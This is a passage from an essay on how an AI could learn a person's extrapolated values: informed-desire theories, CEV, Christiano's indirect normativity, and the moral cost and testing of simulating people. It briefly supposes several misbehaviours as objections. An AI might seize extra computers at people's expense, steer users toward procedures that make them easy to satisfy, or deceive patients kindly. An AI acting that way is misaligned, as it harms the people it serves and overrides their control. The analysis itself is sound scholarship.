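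Sobel doubts that this would work. Suppose an adviser lives first as a monk and then as a racing driver. When the memories return, he has a single outlook shaped by both lives, and remembering the monastery with a driver's taste for speed may be nothing like living there as a monk. The process might also drive him insane. We could require an adviser who would stay sane, but perhaps any such adviser is too different from the actual man to speak for him.

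Members of a parliament need no amnesia because each lives only one life, but none of them can compare all the lives. The monk, for example, may undervalue racing because he has never driven. Yudkowsky would have the AI derive a consistent set of values from its model of the person and apply them to an abstract description of each life, which also avoids the need for amnesia. As with heroin, he would not let how a life seems to the person living it decide its value. He concedes that this replaces one difficulty with another, because the AI has to construct values that include care for the man's future selves without adopting all of their cravings.

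The last objection is that an adviser used to a perfect life might see the actual person as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that they would be better off dead. Yudkowsky suspects that this comes from the habit, seen with the mug, of giving losses double weight. If the adviser's life scores 100, the actual person's 40 and no life 0, then the actual life is a loss of 60 from the adviser's own level, and doubling that loss gives −120. This looks worse than death if the adviser leaves death at 0 because there is no life to compare, but death measured the same way would score −200. An extrapolation has to remove such shifting reference points anyway to reach consistent preferences, and if the adviser scores the outcomes directly, 40 beats 0. This answers the objection if this uneven measurement is the only cause of the verdict, but an adviser whose standards had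 changed could score the actual life below 0 without that bias.

By 2009, Sobel had come to think that informed desires were the most plausible basis for a theory of well-being, though he still saw the difficulty of informing anyone so completely as one of its serious unsolved problems.

### Whether the adviser still speaks for the person

The philosopher Connie Rosati doubts that clear advice from a person's fully informed self would have any authority. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article, she holds that a person's good must connect with what they care about. A woman may not care about what her fully informed self cares about.

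Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, illustrates this doubt by taking full information literally. No human brain could hold it, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, in which complex patterns of light bounce between microscopic mirrors. It thinks the patterns are probably not conscious, and it can't explain their appeal in terms he would understand, except to say that the appeal is a bit like happiness. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, whose appeal he can see, but the being tells him that this would be a ridiculously severe mistake. By hypothesis, he would agree if he went through the process that produced the being, but he doesn't know whether that process would show him something precious or turn him into an alien.

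Carlsmith also asks whether, before putting a dog down, we would consult a galaxy-sized brain that had once been that dog. If not, we need to explain why a similarly enlarged human mind should have authority over a human.

In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) offers a limit that would exclude the mirrors. Shemmer starts from Railton's informed self, which advises the actual person. The informed self can't reasonably want that person to acquire a desire irrationally, so its advice is limited by the information it could reliably convey to them. This resembles the rule Yudkowsky gave for helping a friend. But a strict limit might leave out good things that are hard to convey. For example, someone who has never had children may be unable to grasp from a description how much they would love their own.

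Rosati also observes that people can ask what kind of person to be. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati objects that the full-information theory identifies a person with their current motivations, although their ideals may conflict with these. Beaulieu replies by counting the ideals among the motivations. If a man envies his brother but wants to be generous, his informed self then starts with both the envy and the ideal. CEV does something similar when it includes Fred's hope of hating nobody. But including the ideal doesn't determine whether it should override the envy, and procedures that settle such conflicts differently will produce different informed selves.

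### What justifies improving the person at all

Sobel sets out and responds to an argument by David Enoch, who asks why anyone who thinks desires determine what is good should look beyond people's actual desires. Enoch points out that we charge a watch's battery because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, every reading would be right and charging the battery would be pointless. Similarly, improving a person before asking what they want makes sense if there is an independent truth about their good for them to discover. But the theories Enoch is criticising deny that there is one. He concludes that actual desires fit the spirit of these theories but give bad answers, while idealised desires give better answers but lack a justification the theories can accept.

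Sobel replies with the example of testing which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse the person's palate between flavours, vary the order, and make sure the person is equally hungry each time. They can do this without knowing which flavour will win or believing that one flavour is correct. The precautions give the person an accurate impression of each flavour, and the person's own liking then determines the winner. Similarly, information corrects the false picture behind a desire formed in ignorance, so that the person's desire is for the option as it actually is.

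He also rejects the idea that informed desires are alien to the person. A visitor to a new town who asks a local where to eat is relying on a preference they don't have yet, and it would be strange to refuse the advice for that reason. Enoch himself accepts that his argument doesn't apply to theories that openly propose to revise our ordinary notion of value. Several of the best-known theories of this type do propose that.

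This defence covers only some of the improvements CEV makes. *Knowing more* helps people see their options accurately, as does part of *thinking faster*. But making Fred *more the person he wishes he were* changes how he reacts to options he may already see clearly, and *having grown up further together* with other people can do the same. Those steps need a separate justification, such as the person's own endorsement.

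The ice cream test also works partly because the testers can repeat it. If toothpaste spoils the first flavour, they can put a different flavour first the next day. An AI could similarly vary the order in which simulated versions of a person encounter arguments, which would show whether order matters. If it does, the AI has several idealised versions of the person and no further test to determine which one is right.

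### Where a reflection procedure could come from

Carlsmith used to lean towards the view that idealised desires determine what is valuable for a person, and his objections concern how to choose the procedure for idealising them. He contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot programmed to maximise paperclips by an instruction at a known place in its code. We could make Clippy cleverer and better informed while checking that this instruction stayed the same. People have no such instruction, and if their values are whatever a procedure of reflection produces, nobody can test the procedure by checking whether it preserved them.

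In the easiest of these three cases from Carlsmith, the person only needs to learn a fact. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that aliens have given him a robot that feels nothing. Learning this would end his concern for it without changing his aim of making a real puppy happy. In the other two cases, the answer depends on how the person reflects. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, although he knows the money could save several lives from malaria. He would donate it if he imagined those lives more vividly. Ernesto is trapped under a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his hand, which he can't bring himself to do. He would want to do it if he could consider the matter dispassionately.

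Denny's procedure adds vividness, while Ernesto's removes it. Picturing the cutting more vividly would presumably make Ernesto's decision worse, and a more detached view of malaria might lead Denny to choose a piano. Most people approve of both corrections, but they can't derive both from a single neutral rule about how vividly to imagine things.

Giving a person full information is the most obvious candidate for a procedure that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. Fully informing an altruist presumably includes having her read it. If she learns beforehand that it would convert her too, she might call that brainwashing, even though she would say afterwards that the novel had opened her eyes. The order of reading could also matter, if reading another book first would have made her immune.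 And when two things she wants for their own sake conflict, learning more facts may not be enough for her to decide which to give up.

An AI could instead use the procedure that the person already favours. But people are often as torn about how to reflect as they are about other questions. Carlsmith compares this approach to telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best one. The approach also gives special authority to a person's desires about her own desires. If Harriet sadistically wants a colleague to fail but wishes she didn't, most of us would side with the wish, but we would still need a reason why one of her desires may override another. Finally, the approach leaves no grounds for criticising the procedure she prefers, even if she has unwisely chosen one that locks in her present opinions.

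Saying that she wouldn't choose that procedure if she had thought about it more is circular, because her choice would depend on how she did the thinking. Let C(R) be the procedure that a person would choose after going through procedure R. We could look for a procedure that a person would choose after going through it, so that C(R) = R, but a great many procedures may meet this condition. For example, a process that brainwashed people into caring only about paperclips could also convince them that it was the ideal way to reflect.

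Adding checks doesn't end the regress either. Suppose ten copies of someone think for a thousand years and take no step that another ten copies would reject after thinking for a thousand years themselves. One can still ask why the procedure doesn't use a hundred copies or give them a billion years.

Carlsmith considers two replies. One is that nearly all sensible procedures may converge if they run long enough. The other is that we may be able to tolerate some vagueness, just as some people are bald even though no exact number of hairs makes someone bald. He doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would try to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as they could. If they all reject a life of eating bricks, such a life would be a mistake for him, however much they disagree about other things.

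Carlsmith's worry about passivity would remain even if every procedure converged. Someone whose only rule is to do what they would do with full information can't get an answer from that rule once they have full information. They would be asking what they would do in a situation they are already in, and at some point they have to decide. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealised self might turn out to resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replies that the friend is free to reject that self, since what he would become under certain conditions is one more fact for him to respond to.

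On this view, idealised selves are advisers whom a person may consult and overrule. Carlsmith admits he has no full account of how such a choice could be better than arbitrary, but he notes that it doesn't feel like picking between two identical tins. So even if an AI extrapolated a person's preferences perfectly, the result would not be the person's decision. That is a good reason to show people the result when there is time, but it helps less when the person is unconscious or the AI has to act at once.

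### Reflections that wander

One cautious procedure improves the modeled person in small steps. The AI first models the person rested, unhurried and free from danger, then asks that slightly improved self what the next step should be, and repeats the process. Carlsmith thinks it is reasonable to defer to a self produced this way. We do something similar when we postpone a hard decision until morning.

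Many small steps of reflection risk taking a person far from her original views. Suppose a simulated woman initially gives honesty 50 per cent of the weight when it conflicts with kindness, and each year of reflection moves this figure up or down by one percentage point with equal probability. After n years, the typical distance from the starting point is about √n points, or 10 points after a century, as long as the figure stays clear of 0 and 100. After 10,000 years, the figure could be almost anywhere on the scale, and we could infer almost nothing about it from her original view. Yet each year's self might approve of the next, since they differ by only one point.

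Good arguments could prevent this by pulling her back towards some position. Suppose they also close 5 per cent of the gap each year between her current figure and the one the best arguments support. Her typical distance from that figure then settles at about 3 points, however long she thinks. Long reflection helps in this case, because it removes the effect of where she started.

The two versions look much the same for the first few years, and we can't tell from the arithmetic which is closer to real moral thought. People who expect reflection to converge assume a pull of this kind. Even then, two people might feel a pull towards different figures, so each could reach a stable view without agreeing with the other.

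Supervision might catch some cases where reflection goes astray. In a discussion of Carlsmith's argument, one reader suggested sending simulated copies into a locked room to pursue a risky line of thought. A supervising copy would read their conclusions only if they all passed a lie-detector test on whether they had come across a dangerous idea. This would catch copies that knew something had gone wrong, but not those the idea had converted, since they would honestly report an insight.

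Experiments on people can test a small part of this. Researchers could give 400 volunteers the same arguments about who should receive a scarce kidney, with half reading them in the opposite order. If 60 per cent of one half and 40 per cent of the other then favoured the younger patient, the order would have made a difference of 20 points, far more than chance would normally produce in groups of 200. The researchers could then tell the volunteers about the effect, let them reconsider, and ask again six months later. If the difference persisted, it would be evidence that an extrapolation depends on the order of its steps, but its disappearance would be harder to interpret, because the volunteers might have weighed the arguments properly or merely forgotten them. In either case, we would not learn much about minds with far more knowledge and time.

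Keswani and colleagues' kidney study hints that people's preferences can become more stable without becoming more alike. Some participants relied increasingly on their favourite feature. If they were learning and not just tired, each person's preferences were stabilising, but the preferences of those who began with different favourites may have been growing further apart.

### What an AI can do when the answers differ

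Suppose a city council plans to put robotic snakes in the garden the woman shares with her neighbours. Her AI finds that she welcomes the snakes under half of its reasonable reflection procedures and loathes them under the other half. She objects to venomous snakes under all of them. The AI could respond in at least four ways.

| Response | What the AI does | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
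| Act only where the procedures agree | Opposes venomous snakes and takes no side on robotic ones | Which procedures count |
| Let her choose the procedure | Asks how she wants to settle the matter and follows her answer | How much she should know before answering |
| Add standards that don't rest on wanting | Tells her the truth about the snakes and refuses to trick her into liking them | Which standards to add |
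| Drop the single endpoint | Helps her decide about this garden without expecting the same answer elsewhere | Who decides when people disagree |

If the AI acts only where different ways of reflecting agree, it treats one person's possible selves much as CEV treats different people. It counts one outcome as better than another only if every procedure on its list ranks them that way. Adding a procedure can never create agreement and will often remove it. If each of 20 procedures had an independent 5 per cent chance of departing from the usual ranking, all 20 would agree on only about 36 per cent of questions. Real procedures would agree much more often, since they all start from the same mind. But a single procedure that brainwashed her could block agreement on almost anything, so someone has to judge which procedures are reasonable enough to include. The rule also favours inaction, as ParetoUD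 did, and inaction is no safer if the council installs the snakes in the meantime.

Letting the person choose the procedure fits Carlsmith's conclusion best. *Positive Alignment*, whose contributors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, makes a similar proposal for AI systems that support human flourishing. Some users could pick a system that simply follows instructions, and others one that holds them to their long-term goals. The paper contrasts guidance that people have agreed to with goals that experts impose on them. People can still choose badly out of ignorance, so they should be able to reverse the choice after seeing where the procedure leads. An AI that advises on the choice could also steer people towards whichever procedure makes them easiest to satisfy.

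The third response is to set a minimum that no preference may override. Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose one in their workshop paper *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. The AI's objective is competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, and factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how it may do so. They want to check each part against something other than approval. They suggest testing accuracy by scoring the AI's forecasts, and competence by measuring outcomes that the developers specified in advance, such as whether a business plan produced a viable business. For honesty, they suggest comparing the confidence an AI expresses with the probabilities inside the model.

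They object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because its only test of a correct answer is what people would want. If idealised people would approve of a kindly deception, such as exaggerating a treatment's chances of success so that patients keep taking it, an AI following CEV would deceive them. Under their proposal, the AI may choose its emphasis carefully, as an honest doctor would, but it may not say anything false. They also note that CEV needs accuracy and competence anyway, because both are part of knowing more and thinking faster.

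This protection is useful because it doesn't require a complete theory of reflection. An AI that isn't allowed to lie to the woman about the snakes can do her less harm if its model of her is wrong. But the protection doesn't determine whether she should have the snakes, and Kazeev and Phan don't claim that it does. They leave open a wide range of legitimate disagreements, including individualism against collectivism and economic growth against conservation. Measuring outcomes can't settle such disagreements when the parties dispute which outcome matters.

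The proposal also depends partly on what people want. Kazeev and Phan defend their standards partly on the grounds that people hope for them when they reflect on the AI they would like to have. They also ask researchers to develop systems that learn what people would prefer if they had accurate information about the consequences. This is extrapolation with a short reflection procedure. Critics may add that the standards come from one culture. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence of them belongs to some tradition, but reply that facts and outcomes can prove an AI wrong whatever a population prefers. That reply is convincing for accuracy but weaker for lawfulness, where they have to separate predictable rules from just ones and admit that some governments require AI systems to assert falsehoods.

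The last response is to stop assuming that all reflection ends in the same place. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticises the idea that humanity has a hidden goal for AI to discover and pursue, and describes CEV as perhaps the most perfect expression of that idea. It discusses a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist accept each other's arguments and turn out to share one extrapolated volition. The story makes the assumption of convergence easy to see. It also makes the assumption easy to doubt, because in real disputes each side may remain unmoved by arguments that the other finds decisive.

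*Positive Alignment* replaces the single endpoint with several stable patterns of behaviour, each suited to particular people and circumstances, and with many centres of oversight. This works well for a tutor or a personal assistant, which can treat its users differently. It also avoids much of the damage that a badly chosen procedure could do if every system used it. But the woman and her neighbours share one garden, so the AI can't give each household its own answer. If she would, on reflection, welcome the snakes and the family next door would hate them, the neighbours still need a way to decide.

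## How accurately people can be simulated, and at what moral cost

An AI has to predict how a woman would respond to unfamiliar facts, arguments and experiences to discover that she would welcome robotic snakes under half of the reasonable reflection procedures. The accuracy of such predictions limits both forecasts and extrapolations. Simulating her is the most ambitious way to make them, and a detailed enough simulation of her might be a person too.

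### What a simulation adds to a summary

A summary of the woman's values could be a short list of weights, such as 50 per cent for honesty, 30 per cent for kindness and 20 per cent for peace and quiet. An AI can use the list to score her options, and she can read and correct it. But suppose a friend asks what she thinks of his bad novel, then mentions that he has just resigned from his job to write the sequel. The AI can't work out from the list whether she would take this as a reason to be more honest or more gentle.

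The list also leaves out how she thinks. She might answer her friend at once, or might lie awake, remember a teacher who discouraged her, and change her mind about what kindness requires. A simulation is meant to reproduce those steps as well as the answer. The difference matters for any reflection procedure that includes time to think, because a fixed list of weights gives the same result after a simulated year as after a minute.

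Some models fall between a list of preferences and a simulation of the person. De Font-Reaulx argues that an AI can predict values that people's actions don't show, because human values have a rational structure in which some values generate others. Bayesian theory-of-mind models infer the beliefs and desires that best explain what people do, and he proposes using them to infer values from other values too. For example, if a man cares about his daughter's health and learns that she is allergic to peanuts, the model can infer that he will want a school with a peanut-free kitchen, although he has never chosen a school.

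A model like this needs far less detail than a simulation, and it should work well when a new preference follows from an old one. It should do worse when preferences or behavior change without reasoning. For example, Giang came to enjoy frivolity by spending time with Gail, and the psychology professor drifted to the left side of the room without forming any belief about why.

### A simulated person who defines the goal

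The fullest proposal for defining an AI's goal by a simulated person's thinking comes from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to work out what is worth doing, instead of a list of things worth doing. The proposal has four steps:

1. Make a mathematical model of one person's brain.
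2. Specify an environment in which the modelled person can spend centuries thinking about what is good, with a powerful computer to help.
3. Let U be whatever utility function the person arrives at, meaning a rule that gives each possible world a number for how good it is.
4. Have the AI choose the actions that it expects to make U highest.

This is an extrapolation, E(M, R), in which M is the modelled brain and R is the centuries of thought. Unlike the extrapolations described so far, it is defined in terms of a simulation, but the AI doesn't have to run one. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the proposal, compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰. That number has an exact definition, and although nobody could find it by counting, mathematicians can estimate it closely. The hope is that an AI could estimate U in a similar way. It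 might conclude quite early, for instance, that the person would never come to favour a solar system full of paperclips.

The essay *Indirect decision theory* defines utility in almost the same way, as how good its author would judge a world to be after an idealised process of reflection. The AI should then take the action with the highest expected utility. It isn't obvious how to calculate what to expect "given" an action, but the essay argues that people can leave that question to the AI as well.

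Christiano thought his proposal was the first precise specification of a goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. A precise goal can easily fail to meet even this modest standard, as the example of the machine that mass-produces smiling figures shows.

#### Moral choices in the specification

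According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the proposal hides moral judgements in technical decisions. Hunger makes the blogger less charitable and worse at thinking, which is a reason to leave it out of the model. But the ability to suffer, including from hunger, may be part of what makes people care about others. One could model hunger and let the person make decisions only after eating, but that too would be a judgement about what good moral thinking requires. The model may also need to include legs and a couch, because the blogger thinks best while walking or lying face down on a couch.

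Someone also has to decide how long the simulation lasts. The blogger points out that people have argued about right and wrong for thousands of years, whereas nobody has strong intuitions about the proper length of a simulation. Small yearly changes can also add up to drift over centuries of simulated thought.

These are choices about R, so every extrapolation faces the same difficulty. But a precise definition lets designers vary one detail at a time. If the AI estimates that the person would reach the same conclusions with and without hunger, the designers don't need to settle what hunger contributes to ethics. If the conclusions differ, they at least know that they have to defend their decision about hunger.

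Even asking for the answer as a utility function involves a moral assumption. A utility function ranks worlds, which suits people who judge actions by their results. After two centuries, the simulated person might decide that some acts are wrong whatever their results. They could give a very low number to any world whose history contains such an act, but this would not fully capture their view, because an AI following the function could still commit one such act to prevent five others.

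The blogger also objects that one person's brain would determine the goal for everybody. He prefers CEV, which includes everyone. This is a serious objection to a plan for governing the world, but not to a personal assistant, since the assistant's user is the obvious person to model.

#### A goal that is nearly right

The simulated person might also overlook something. Suppose 20 things matter to them and they remember 19. A utility function based on those 19 would agree with the complete one about most everyday choices, but an AI that maximised it would sacrifice any amount of the missing thing for a tiny gain in one of the others. The blogger connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it.

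He also considers the reply that the best utility function might stand out so clearly that nearly everyone who thought for long enough would find it, even after first settling on a worse one. He accepts that this is possible but would not bet the future of conscious life on it. Asking the simulated person to check their work for another century would help with things they had forgotten, but not with things they had stopped caring about along the way.

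#### Whether an AI could use the definition

An early AI might be unable to work out anything useful about centuries of imaginary thought. Defenders can reply that ordinary people already understand the proposal well enough to guess some of its results, so an equally capable AI should too. It could also observe or question real people to learn how the modelled person would think. But an AI trying to improve its estimate of U has a reason to acquire more computers, perhaps at the expense of the people it is supposed to help.

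The AI's policy π might also affect the answer, even though the extrapolation was supposed to be independent of π. If the simulated person tries to predict what the AI would do with each possible U, those predictions influence which U they choose. Designers could keep all information about the AI out of the simulated environment, but with centuries and a powerful computer, the simulated person might build their own model of the AI.

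The people in such a definition would also live in conditions very unlike ours, which makes them hard to predict and may lead them to strange conclusions. A later version of the proposal therefore relies on people living in the real world under an AI's protection. They say what they want their future to look like, or leave that decision to their later selves. The AI predicts their answers and uses them to decide what to do now. This is partly a forecast, because the people are meant to be almost indistinguishable from those who will exist, and partly an extrapolation, because the AI shields their thinking from interference.

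These people would have a stake in the result. Suppose one of them realises that the AI made a serious mistake decades earlier. If she reports it, the AI will steer towards a different future in which she may never exist, so she could prefer to say that all is well. Her satisfaction would be a poor guide to whether the AI should bring about her world, much as Deborah's gladness about her child was a poor guide to whether Deborah should have waited three months.

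### What a test of accuracy has to show

All these proposals need a model that predicts the right person. Suppose a company interviews 100 people at length, gives each transcript to a language model, and has the model predict whether that person would accept a robot carer in old age. Of the 100 people, 80 actually say yes. The table compares three hypothetical ways of predicting their answers.

| Method | Predicted share saying yes | Correct predictions about individuals |
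|---|---|---|
| Predict yes for everyone | 100% | 80 |
| Predict yes for 80 people picked at random | 80% | 68 on average |
| Use the interviews, with 5 mistakes in each direction | 80% | 90 |

The random method matches the population's overall split of answers exactly, yet it predicts individuals less accurately than guessing yes for everyone. An accuracy of 80 per cent would therefore be worthless here, although it would be impressive if the question had ten equally popular answers. Researchers must report a baseline that uses no personal information. They should also report accuracy for individuals separately from accuracy for the group, because an AI that serves one person needs to predict that person's answers.

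A model's accuracy is harder to judge when people are inconsistent. Participants in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study sometimes changed their answer when they saw the same pair of patients again, so some of a model's apparent errors would have been correct in another session. One way to adjust for this is to divide the model's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. If a model is right 68 per cent of the time and people repeat themselves 85 per cent of the time, its adjusted score is 80 per cent. That score is less impressive when compared with a baseline that is right 60 per cent of the time, which would have an adjusted score of 71 per cent.

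The adjusted score is useful, but it can exceed 100 per cent. If a man says yes nine times out of ten, independently each time, the chance that two of his answers match is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent. A model that always predicts yes will be right 90 per cent of the time, so its adjusted score is 90/82, or about 110 per cent. The model predicts him better than his previous answer does because it captures his usual view and ignores the noise.

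Simulations are likely to be least accurate for people whose answers and decision rules are both unstable, as they were in the kidney study. These may be the people for whom reflection would make the most difference and extrapolation most needs a good model.

#### Predicting a change

A copy that gave all of a person's present answers and never changed them would score perfectly if tested today. A perfect score therefore would not show that a model can forecast what someone will want in ten years.

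To test a forecast, researchers have to record the predictions, wait, and compare their accuracy with that of a rule that predicts nobody will change. Suppose 85 out of 100 people give the same answer to a yes-or-no question ten years later. The no-change rule gets 85 right. A model that correctly predicts 6 of the 15 changes, but wrongly predicts that 4 other people will change, gets 87 right. That is only two more than the rule, and the model still missed the other 9 changes. Its accuracy on the people who changed is more informative than its overall accuracy.

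No model could predict every detail of a person's future. Yudkowsky notes that quantum randomness would make a simulation diverge from the real person, however much computing power it had. He doubts that even a very powerful AI could predict that you will walk into a particular barbershop in Spokane five years from now. A forecast of someone's values should therefore give probabilities, and a fair test would check whether predictions made with 70 per cent confidence come true about 70 per cent of the time.

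Two human forecasts would make better comparisons than the no-change rule, and one is the person's own. People know things about themselves that no interview brings out, but they may find it hard to imagine caring about something they don't care about yet, as many future parents do. If an AI can't predict a user's later wishes better than the user can, its forecast gives it little reason to overrule them.

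The other comes from someone close to them. Doctors ask relatives what an unconscious patient would want, and Margo's family might have been asked to guess whether she would still stand by her document. A relative who knows the patient's history well may still answer according to their own wishes. Researchers could check for this by asking patients what they want, and separately asking relatives what the patient would want and what they would want for themselves. If a daughter's predictions match her own wishes more closely than her father's, she is probably projecting. Language models could make a similar mistake by attributing the most common views in their training data to everyone.

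An extrapolation is harder to check because the idealised self will never exist. Researchers can only test short periods of reflection, for example by giving real people accurate information and a month to think, then comparing their conclusions with predictions made beforehand. Accurate predictions would support trusting the model with questions like the glass of bleach, but would give much weaker support for predictions about fifty years of growing up, and almost none for predictions about a person who thinks for centuries.

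### When the model might be a person

A simulation that reproduces how someone thinks may also reproduce how they feel. If the simulated woman lies awake worrying about her friend's novel, she may actually feel that worry. In *Do simulated lives matter?*, the philosopher David Chalmers asks when it is morally permissible to create a simulation and when to end one. An AI that used detailed simulations to learn people's values would face both questions every time it ran one.

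An AI that ran 1,000 simulations of one user, each lasting fifty years, would create 50,000 years of simulated life. Even if there were a 1 per cent chance that the simulations were conscious, the expected amount of conscious life would be 500 years, or about six eighty-year lifetimes. Doing the same for eight billion people would create 400 trillion simulated years. Many of those years could be unpleasant, because an AI predicting how people would respond to grief or fear has a reason to simulate both.

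The user's permission doesn't solve the problem. A copy made today would remember agreeing to the simulation, but only the copy would live through the fifty years and then be switched off. In Iain M. Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata*, some civilisations avoid simulating living beings altogether, and others simulate them only if they intend to keep the simulation running indefinitely. Others think that switching it off is harmless if it happens instantly and without warning. Running it indefinitely would avoid killing anyone, but answering each question about a user's values would then create another person to look after.

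#### Predicting populations instead

Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that people often asked him whether CEV would need simulations so detailed that they became people. He pointed out that he could imagine other people and roughly predict their actions without creating new people in his imagination. An AI might likewise predict general features of what people would want without simulating anyone thought by thought.

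He accepted that avoiding conscious simulations might limit how accurately an AI could predict individuals. But CEV concerns what humanity as a whole would want, and predictions about a large population can be much more reliable. In his example, a rough extrapolation might give 99 per cent confidence that 78 to 82 per cent of people would agree with a proposition. He thought this could be enough for what he called emergency first aid, meaning help that nearly everyone would obviously want, while people keep control of other decisions.

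Simple statistics support part of this. If about 80 per cent of a population would agree, an estimate from *n* independently sampled people has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*). An AI would need to sample roughly 2,650 people to be 99 per cent confident that its estimate was within two percentage points. So even if detailed simulations were unavoidable, it could simulate only those people instead of all eight billion. At fifty years each, that would be about 130,000 simulated years instead of 400 billion.

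The calculation assumes that the simulations are accurate and that the people reach their views independently. In CEV, people grow up further together, so they can influence one another and their views can all shift in the same direction. The AI would then have to simulate several separate societies to see how much the result varies. A larger sample also doesn't correct an error that all the simulations share. If the simulations wrongly make people kinder whenever they learn more, the AI will overestimate agreement about kindness however many people it includes.

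The answer also doesn't help much with learning one person's values. From the fact that 80 per cent of people would, on reflection, accept a robot carer, an AI could infer very little about whether a particular woman would. It could improve the prediction by looking at people who resemble her, without making a detailed copy of anyone. But this method is most likely to miss her unusual values, which are a large part of the reason for modelling her at all.

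#### What a ban on conscious simulations could distort

Yudkowsky called it a "worrying possibility" that such a ban could bias the extrapolation or stop it from getting started. For example, if caring about hungry people depends partly on knowing what hunger feels like, a model that can't feel hunger may underestimate how much a person would come to care. The same could be true of pain, loneliness and grief. An AI could try to study how these feelings affect real people's judgement and add those effects to the model as rules, but it would have little evidence about how the feelings would affect someone with far more knowledge or time than anyone has had.

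In a later discussion he wrote that he still had no good idea how an AI could represent someone's values about conscious experiences without being conscious itself. He compared the difficulty to modelling how things get wet without modelling water. The comparison may be too pessimistic for familiar cases. People who have never broken a leg can predict quite well that someone with a broken leg will want a doctor, because they have seen or heard what others do. The comparison seems more apt for experiences nobody has had, where there are no past reactions to learn from.

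A reasonable policy would be to use the least detailed model that can answer the question. Many useful predictions, including those about bleach and lemonade, require no simulation. For a harder question, the AI could ask the actual person, who already exists and can stop thinking about it at any time. Simulating fifty years of a person's development would need a much stronger justification, particularly since nobody could check the result.

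Any such policy needs a line between models that might be people and models that are not. Where to draw it is a moral question that people might hope to settle by extrapolation, but Yudkowsky saw that banning conscious simulations could prevent an AI from working out what people would decide. The designers would therefore have to draw a provisional line themselves before running any detailed simulation. If the line is too cautious, they lose some accuracy but can revise it later, whereas if it is too loose, simulated people may suffer before anyone discovers the mistake.

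## What each target lets an AI learn and test

An AI has to learn its model of a person from evidence, and its designers need a way to check whether it learned correctly. Forecasts and extrapolations differ in both respects.

### What waiting can show

An AI can test a forecast F(M, π, t) by waiting until date t, but only for the policy it followed. Suppose an AI predicts that a bored accountant will want to become a teacher if it suggests evening classes, and will want to stay in accountancy if it doesn't. It suggests the classes, and a year later he wants to teach. This matches the first prediction, but the second can't be tested because nobody can observe what he would have wanted without the suggestion.

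An experiment can estimate how many people in a group would want to teach without the suggestion, but it can't show whether a particular person who got the suggestion would have wanted to teach without it. Suppose the designers randomly choose 500 accountants to get the suggestion and 500 others to go without it, and 30 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second end up wanting to teach. The suggestion then raised the share by about 10 points. That result could mean that it persuaded 10 per cent of people and changed no one else's mind, or that it persuaded 30 per cent and dissuaded the 20 per cent who would otherwise have wanted to teach.

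An AI that predicts what users will ask for, keep or return can compare each prediction with the outcome and adjust its model. It can make thousands of these predictions a day, so it is corrected often. This works best over short periods, because a ten-year forecast can't be checked until the model that made it is ten years old, when its designers will care more about improving its successor.

The designers of an extrapolation E(M, R) can't test it by waiting until a set date to see whether it came true. They can take real people through short periods of reflection, check the facts the extrapolation relies on (such as whether a glass holds bleach), and explain the result to the person to see whether they accept it. All these checks get harder as R gets longer.

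### Why behaviour does not separate values from mistakes

An AI can predict that the thirsty woman will drink from the glass using only her pattern of behaviour. To work out what she would want if she knew about the bleach, it also has to separate her values from her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone does not determine how to separate the two.

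Write v for a person's values and b for what the person does in every possible situation. A *planner*, p, is whatever leads from values to behaviour, including all the person's biases and errors. An explanation of the person is then a pair (p, v) that satisfies

p(v) = b.

Any values can satisfy this equation, because there is always a planner that produces b regardless of v. Here are four explanations of why the woman drinks.

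| Explanation | Her values | How she decides | What an AI serving those values does |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary mistake | Water 10, bleach −1,000 | She is 99.9 per cent sure it is water | Keeps the glass from her |
| A taste for bleach | Drinking this bleach 8.99 | She knows what it is | Passes her the glass |
| Reversed choice | Water −10, bleach 1,000 | She is 99.9 per cent sure it is water, and always picks what she expects to be worse | Passes her the glass |
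| No values | Everything 0 | She drinks automatically | Has nothing to aim at |

The woman who likes bleach assigns drinking a value of 8.99, as the mistaken woman does, so she makes the same choice. Giving her the true belief doesn't change her choice, because she already has that belief.

Telling the woman what is in the glass would not reveal whether she likes bleach. The mistaken woman would put it down because she dislikes bleach. The reversed chooser would also put it down, because she would expect drinking it to be wonderful and would avoid it for that reason. The two behave identically in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows what the person would do in all circumstances, so no further experiment on her behaviour could help.

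Scientists usually reject explanations like reversed choice because they seem needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that reproduces someone's behaviour needs only a few more lines to become an explanation in which the person values doing whatever they do, or values nothing and acts automatically. No explanation can be much shorter, because each must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. Reversing both the values and the planner adds little more than two minus signs. We therefore can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite by choosing the simpler explanation.

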